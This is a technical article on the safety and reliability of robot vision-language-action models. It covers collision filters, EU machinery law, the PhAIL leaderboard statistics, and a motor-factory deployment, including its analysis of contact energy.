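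Filters reduce collisions, but a collision rate of 27% is far from the reliability of a protective stop. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system perceives it perfectly, and they attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. Agarwal's results suggest that perception is only part of the problem. For a hazard that moved 300 millimetres away, the collision rate was 46.0% without a filter, 22.4% when the filter used camera tracking, and still 18.4% when it received the hazard's exact shape and motion. Collisions may also occur because the filter does not guard the elbow and upper arm, and because it only approximately predicts how the arm's links move.

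The hazards also moved at only 50 millimetres a second, and the filter updated their position every quarter of a second. A person moving at 1.6 metres a second covers 40 centimetres in that time.

Another weakness is that Agarwal's program carries out the VLA's original command when no command satisfies every constraint. Parma and colleagues' controller instead brakes as hard as it can, which is the better default beside people.

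### What a filter cannot know

A filter can only enforce limits around things it has located. If a person is hidden behind a shelf, *h* contains no term for them and the command passes unchanged. Even when an obstacle is visible, the filter still needs its position. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that received the true positions of obstacles preserved safety and task success more reliably than filters that had to infer them from images. Parma and colleagues checked the person's position with a camera and a radar sensor. A second sensor would also have helped in the assembly trials, where the robot tended to bump hands near the edge of the camera's view.

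The filter may also protect the wrong object, as it did in six of 624 rollouts when Agarwal's system misidentified the hazard. A collision filter cannot check whether the VLA is reaching for the right object. When π0.5 picks up the soup instead of the salad dressing, the movement can still satisfy every constraint.

A cup of hot coffee has the same shape as an empty one, so a distance constraint lets the arm carry either over someone's lap. It also lets the gripper release an object before the person has hold of it, because opening the gripper need not bring the arm closer to anything. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Gu, Cheng and Gao, proposes having a language model infer rules, such as not carrying liquid over electronics, which the filter then enforces. The filter can then cover more hazards, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to enforcing the rules, so it doesn't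 help if the language model fails to infer one about the coffee.

### Machinery law and learned controllers

Following ISO 10218 is one voluntary way to meet the EU's legal requirements for machinery, according to the annex on EU law in the Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). Since 7 September 2026, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), EU law has presumed that a robot built to the 2025 edition meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

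That presumption rests on the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the new Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. The Commission's decision repeals the directive's list of standards on the same day, so the presumption can continue only if the Commission lists the standard under the regulation. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), there is no transition period.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess any machine in which "self-evolving" machine learning performs a safety function. Gowling WLG takes this to include all machine learning used for safety, but the wording less clearly covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Either way, manufacturers have a legal reason to keep the model out of the protective stop. A machine is much less likely to need this assessment if its VLA only moves the arm and conventional sensors and controllers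 protect people than if a neural network decides whether someone is in the way.

The rules specific to AI in machinery will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In July 2026 the EU took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that imposes its full requirements for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. They include duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

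Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the resulting gap, in which no equivalent AI-specific duties apply to safety components in machinery. Manufacturers must still meet the general requirements for safe machinery in the meantime, so the gap affects only how they must test, document and monitor the AI.

No harmonised standard appears to cover robot controllers learned from data either. The main additions to ISO 10218 that Hartmann and colleagues describe concern collaborative applications, cybersecurity and conventional safety software, and none of the standards the Commission listed in September is specifically about learned control. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers the use of AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. A manufacturer can therefore certify the stop, the speed limit and the force limit around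 a VLA, but has no agreed test for the model itself.

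## Sustained work: a public leaderboard and a factory deployment

A warehouse or factory robot may repeat one operation hundreds of times in a shift, so a failure rate too small to notice in 20 rollouts can mean several interruptions a day. The Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL), which Positronic Robotics opened in spring 2026, tests models on this kind of repetitive work with a real arm.

### Moving items from one bin to another

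In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a Franka Research 3 arm with a two-jaw gripper moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. A program picks the next model at random. The operator doesn't know which model is running and may intervene only to trigger a safety stop. The time limit is 30 seconds per item.

Arkhangelskiy trained four models on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total, using each developer's default settings. For comparison, people controlled the same arm remotely in 396 rollouts.

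The analysis uses a curve *F*(*t*), the share of items that the arm has placed within *t* seconds. An item counts as a permanent failure if it lands outside the workspace, still lies on the table when the rollout ends, or causes a safety stop. If the arm runs out of time, it has only been slow, so the analysis records that the item took longer than the time observed. The curve therefore levels off at 1 minus the rate of permanent failures. Its final height measures reliability, and how early it rises measures speed.

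The average time per item, with a cap of 240 seconds that also applies to permanent failures, combines the two:

average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t*

| | Average time per item | Throughput relative to remote control | Rollouts with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 2.0% |
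| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 18.6% |

The two best models took about seven times as long as a person operating the same arm by remote control, which is itself slower than the normal human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item. In Positronic's *Nebius Build Berlin* slides (April 2026), the best model reached 5% of human throughput and ran for about four minutes between human assists.

Which model comes first depends on the measure. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds (51%, against 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT), π0.5 had the highest relative throughput, and ACT most often beat the human operator's time. No single measure settles which model is best, because lost items matter more in some jobs than in others. Suppose one robot takes a minute per item and places 95% of them, while another takes 15 seconds and places 80%. In an hour, the slow robot places 57 items and loses 3, and the fast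 one places 192 and loses 48. The fast robot is better if the items are spoons that someone can pick up later, but not if they are glass.

### VLAs, video models and general models

The leaderboard now includes newer models. Reports from late November 2026 listed scores of 94.7% for human remote control, 71.2% for the best model, 64.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.6% for π0.5. These scores cannot be compared with the throughput column above, where the human operator is at 100% by definition. They also provide little information about speed, which was the main obstacle in earlier tests of Astra.

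It is no longer unusual for a general model to outperform a VLA. NVIDIA labels entries by type on its leaderboard for RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. AMP1, built on a language model that works as an agent, succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 rollouts (86.0%). The best entry labelled as a VLA, BiMind v0.5, reached 49.2%, and the best labelled as a world-action model, Praxis-1, reached 46.2%. These two had 1,200 rollouts each, so the three-point gap between them could be chance, but AMP1's lead is too large to be.

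Rankings also go out of date quickly. In September, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presented a seven-billion-parameter world-action model as the new leader on RoboLab, but the model has since dropped to joint sixth. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best available policy on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that this policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to late November. PhAIL's results from May are therefore more useful for learning how to measure reliability than for judging what the best robot can do now.

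### What a success rate can prove

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed result. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates it directly from the binomial distribution. It excludes a true rate if, at that rate, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one is below 2.5%, or if the probability of a result at least as low is below 2.5%.

In an example from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 rollouts could have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 rollouts, the range narrows to 88.0–91.8%.

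A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of reliability. If a robot's true success rate is *p*, its chance of succeeding in all ten attempts is *p*¹⁰, which is about 2.5% when *p* is 0.69. A robot that succeeds ten times out of ten could still fail almost one time in three in the long run.

In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a Robocurve test in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using a real arm. New control software let it send several commands without waiting for another response from the model. Its score rose from 5 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 19 to 81% before the change and 69 to 100% after it. If the software made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is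 very uncertain.

Showing that a robot rarely fails takes many consecutive trials without a failure. If the robot fails each trial with probability *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For *f* = 1%, this falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so about 300 failure-free trials are needed to put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

Comparing two models takes more rollouts than researchers usually run. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a difference of five percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of rollouts. In a survey of 13 well-known robot papers, the usual number was 10 to 20 rollouts per condition, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals.

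PhAIL gets more information from each rollout by comparing the whole curves *F*(*t*) instead of success at one time limit. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between two models' curves, averaged over the four objects. With 25 to 30 rollouts per object, this test usually detected the differences between ACT and the two leading models, which the yes-or-no measures did not. It couldn't distinguish π0.5 from GR00T. The test shows only that two curves differ, so it doesn't establish which model is better when the curves cross.

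All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Items in the same rollout share lighting and a starting layout, so Arkhangelskiy calculates intervals using the rollout rather than the item as the unit.

### From failures per task to failures per shift

The expected number of failures in a shift is the failure rate multiplied by the number of tasks. The table is based on 500 tasks in an eight-hour shift, or one every 58 seconds.

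| Success per task | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Chance of a shift without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 10 minutes | practically zero |
| 97% | 15 | 32 minutes | practically zero |
| 99% | 5 | 1.6 hours | 0.7% |
| 99.4% | 3 | 2.7 hours | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 16 hours | 61% |

π0.5's 97% on LIBERO would mean that someone has to help the robot every half hour. In practice, failures also tend to come in clusters. A worn tool can spoil one part after another until somebody notices, so the average hides both very good shifts and very bad ones.

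### What the robot in the motor factory had learned

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes how engineers at the robot maker Neuromeka automated a job on the company's production line in Pohang, South Korea. A two-armed robot picks up the core of an electric motor, places it in a holder, pushes three cables through holes in its circuit board and solders them. The cables are flexible, and the clearance between cable and hole is 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres.

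Most of the structure is conventional. A program with a fixed sequence of states decides which step comes next and which hole to use, and the arms follow taught paths wherever the work is always the same. The team used learning for three parts of the handling:

- To pick up a motor, a network looks at the wrist camera's image and predicts how far the gripper is from the right position. The arm moves, and the cycle repeats until the remaining correction is below half a centimetre and half a degree. A fixed movement then closes the gripper.
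- To insert a cable, a small imitation-learning network receives the position of the target hole and close-up images of it. It outputs short movements and the probability that the cable is in.
- To solder, a network of the same design guides the tip of the iron to the hole.

None of these is a VLA, because none takes an instruction in words. Each needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data. A force sensor under the motor detects a stuck cable, which the cameras often miss. The arm then pulls back a few millimetres and tries again.

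The team tested a VLA as an alternative by fine-tuning π0.5 on equally small datasets, and gave each method 150 trials per task. Their own controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time on all three tasks, and π0.5 did worse on each. It often gripped the motor at the wrong angle, and changing the instruction did not redirect it to a new hole. The comparison shows that specialised controllers need less data, but it doesn't show that a VLA can't do the job. π0.5 had 185 demonstrations of the insertion and no close-up images. Yue and colleagues reached 95% with a tighter plug, using 500 demonstrations per task and a changed training method.

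### Five hours on the production line

The robot produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. It completed 322 of 324 cable connections, a success rate of 99.4%, with an interval from 97.8 to 99.9%. Both failures involved the black cable. Each motor has one black cable, so two motors were affected and 98.1% had no faults. At the same pace and failure rate, an eight-hour shift would include about 500 connections and three failures, though the interval corresponds to a range from fewer than one failure to eleven.

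The two failures had the same cause. The cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent and then snapped in. As it vibrated, it was fully inserted for a moment, and the network reported success. The program moved on, and the cable settled back halfway. The effect resembles state hallucination, but the network's report was briefly correct. The team later changed the program to require the success signal to last half a second.

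The run's 5 hours and 10 minutes exclude three stoppages, one when solder jammed in the feeder and two when an operator forgot to load cables. Counting the two repairs, which took 47 seconds each, people had to step in five times outside their routine work, or about once an hour. At that rate, they would step in eight times a shift, more than twice the number of failed connections.

The robot needed 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. Pausing and slowing down for people raised its average to 172 seconds, or 21 motors an hour. A worker who takes the ten-minute break per hour that Korean rules require would also make about 21. The benefit is that the worker can do other work in the meantime, such as running another machine and testing finished motors. The team calculates that this nearly doubles the output of that stage, but raises the output of the whole process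 by only about 5%.

Intervention counts like these are scarce for other workplaces. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) describes how BMW and the start-up mimic robotics tested a video-based model on real car parts. After two hours of demonstrations, the robot completed the last stage of sorting foam covers into a rack in 31 of 40 trials. The confidence interval for the success rate is about 62 to 89%. Trials of a single stage also don't show how often a robot would need help during a shift.

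### Sharing the cell with workers

The motor robot had no fence. Workers came to it every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take away finished motors. A laser scanner measured the surroundings in three dimensions, and a neural network estimated ten times a second which parts of the space were occupied. The arms stopped if someone entered the stop zone, which covered the robot's working area. They slowed to 70% of normal speed if someone entered the slow-down zone, which extended 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. A coloured light showed which mode was active.

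The team replayed recordings from the production of ten motors to estimate how much the monitor slows the work. The monitor added 9% to production time, while a simpler rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 centimetres of the table would have added 23%. Neuromeka describes the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification. Because a neural network performs the safety function, a commercial version might need the outside assessment that EU machinery law will require.

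The contact analysis covers the case where an arm hits someone in the slow-down zone. It compares the highest kinetic energy of each arm's end with published energy limits for parts of the body, rather than with the force limits that accompany ISO 10218.

| Body part | Limit | Right arm (0.295 J), share of limit | Left arm (0.167 J), share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 268% | 152% |
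| Hand | 0.49 J | 60% | 34% |
| Lower arm | 1.30 J | 23% | 13% |
| Upper arm | 1.50 J | 20% | 11% |
| Chest | 1.60 J | 18% | 10% |

At 70% speed, both arms stay within the limits for the hands, arms and chest but exceed the limit for the face. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the speed that would also protect the face is

70% · √(0.11 / 0.295) = 43%

of normal. The team did not use this lower speed in the factory. They considered contact with the head unlikely because the ends of the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. That holds for someone standing upright, but a worker who bends down to inspect a motor puts their face at that height. Changing the speed limit requires no retraining, so 43% seems the safer default.

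By the same formula, the right arm would carry about 0.60 joules at full speed, which exceeds the limit for a hand. Staying within the limit therefore depends on the monitor. The analysis assumes a blunt impact after which the body part can move away. It does not cover a trapped hand or contact with the hot, pointed tip of the soldering iron.

### Why laboratory scores transfer poorly

A model's score can depend on conditions that a laboratory keeps fixed. When Arkhangelskiy's team rearranged the camera and bins, GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points, far more than the gap between the leading models. If a factory mounts its camera in a different position, the rate could rise or fall by a similar amount.

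Some conditions appear only on site. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* collects examples from robot companies. A walking robot that could handle almost every floor tripped on one kind of high-friction carpet. A warehouse simulation had workers going to the nearest robot, but the real workers didn't. Some older robots shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of place, a fault that a short test of a new machine would miss.

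Laboratory rollouts also start from a prepared scene. In a workplace, each task starts with the scene as the previous task left it, so a dropped part can block the next grasp. Even PhAIL's throughput figures exclude the time people spend on resets and repairs.

Failures also come from the work around the robot. Of the five unplanned interventions in the motor factory, one was for jammed solder and two were for missing sets of cables. These three were unrelated to the robot's learned movements, so a benchmark of those movements would not have recorded them.
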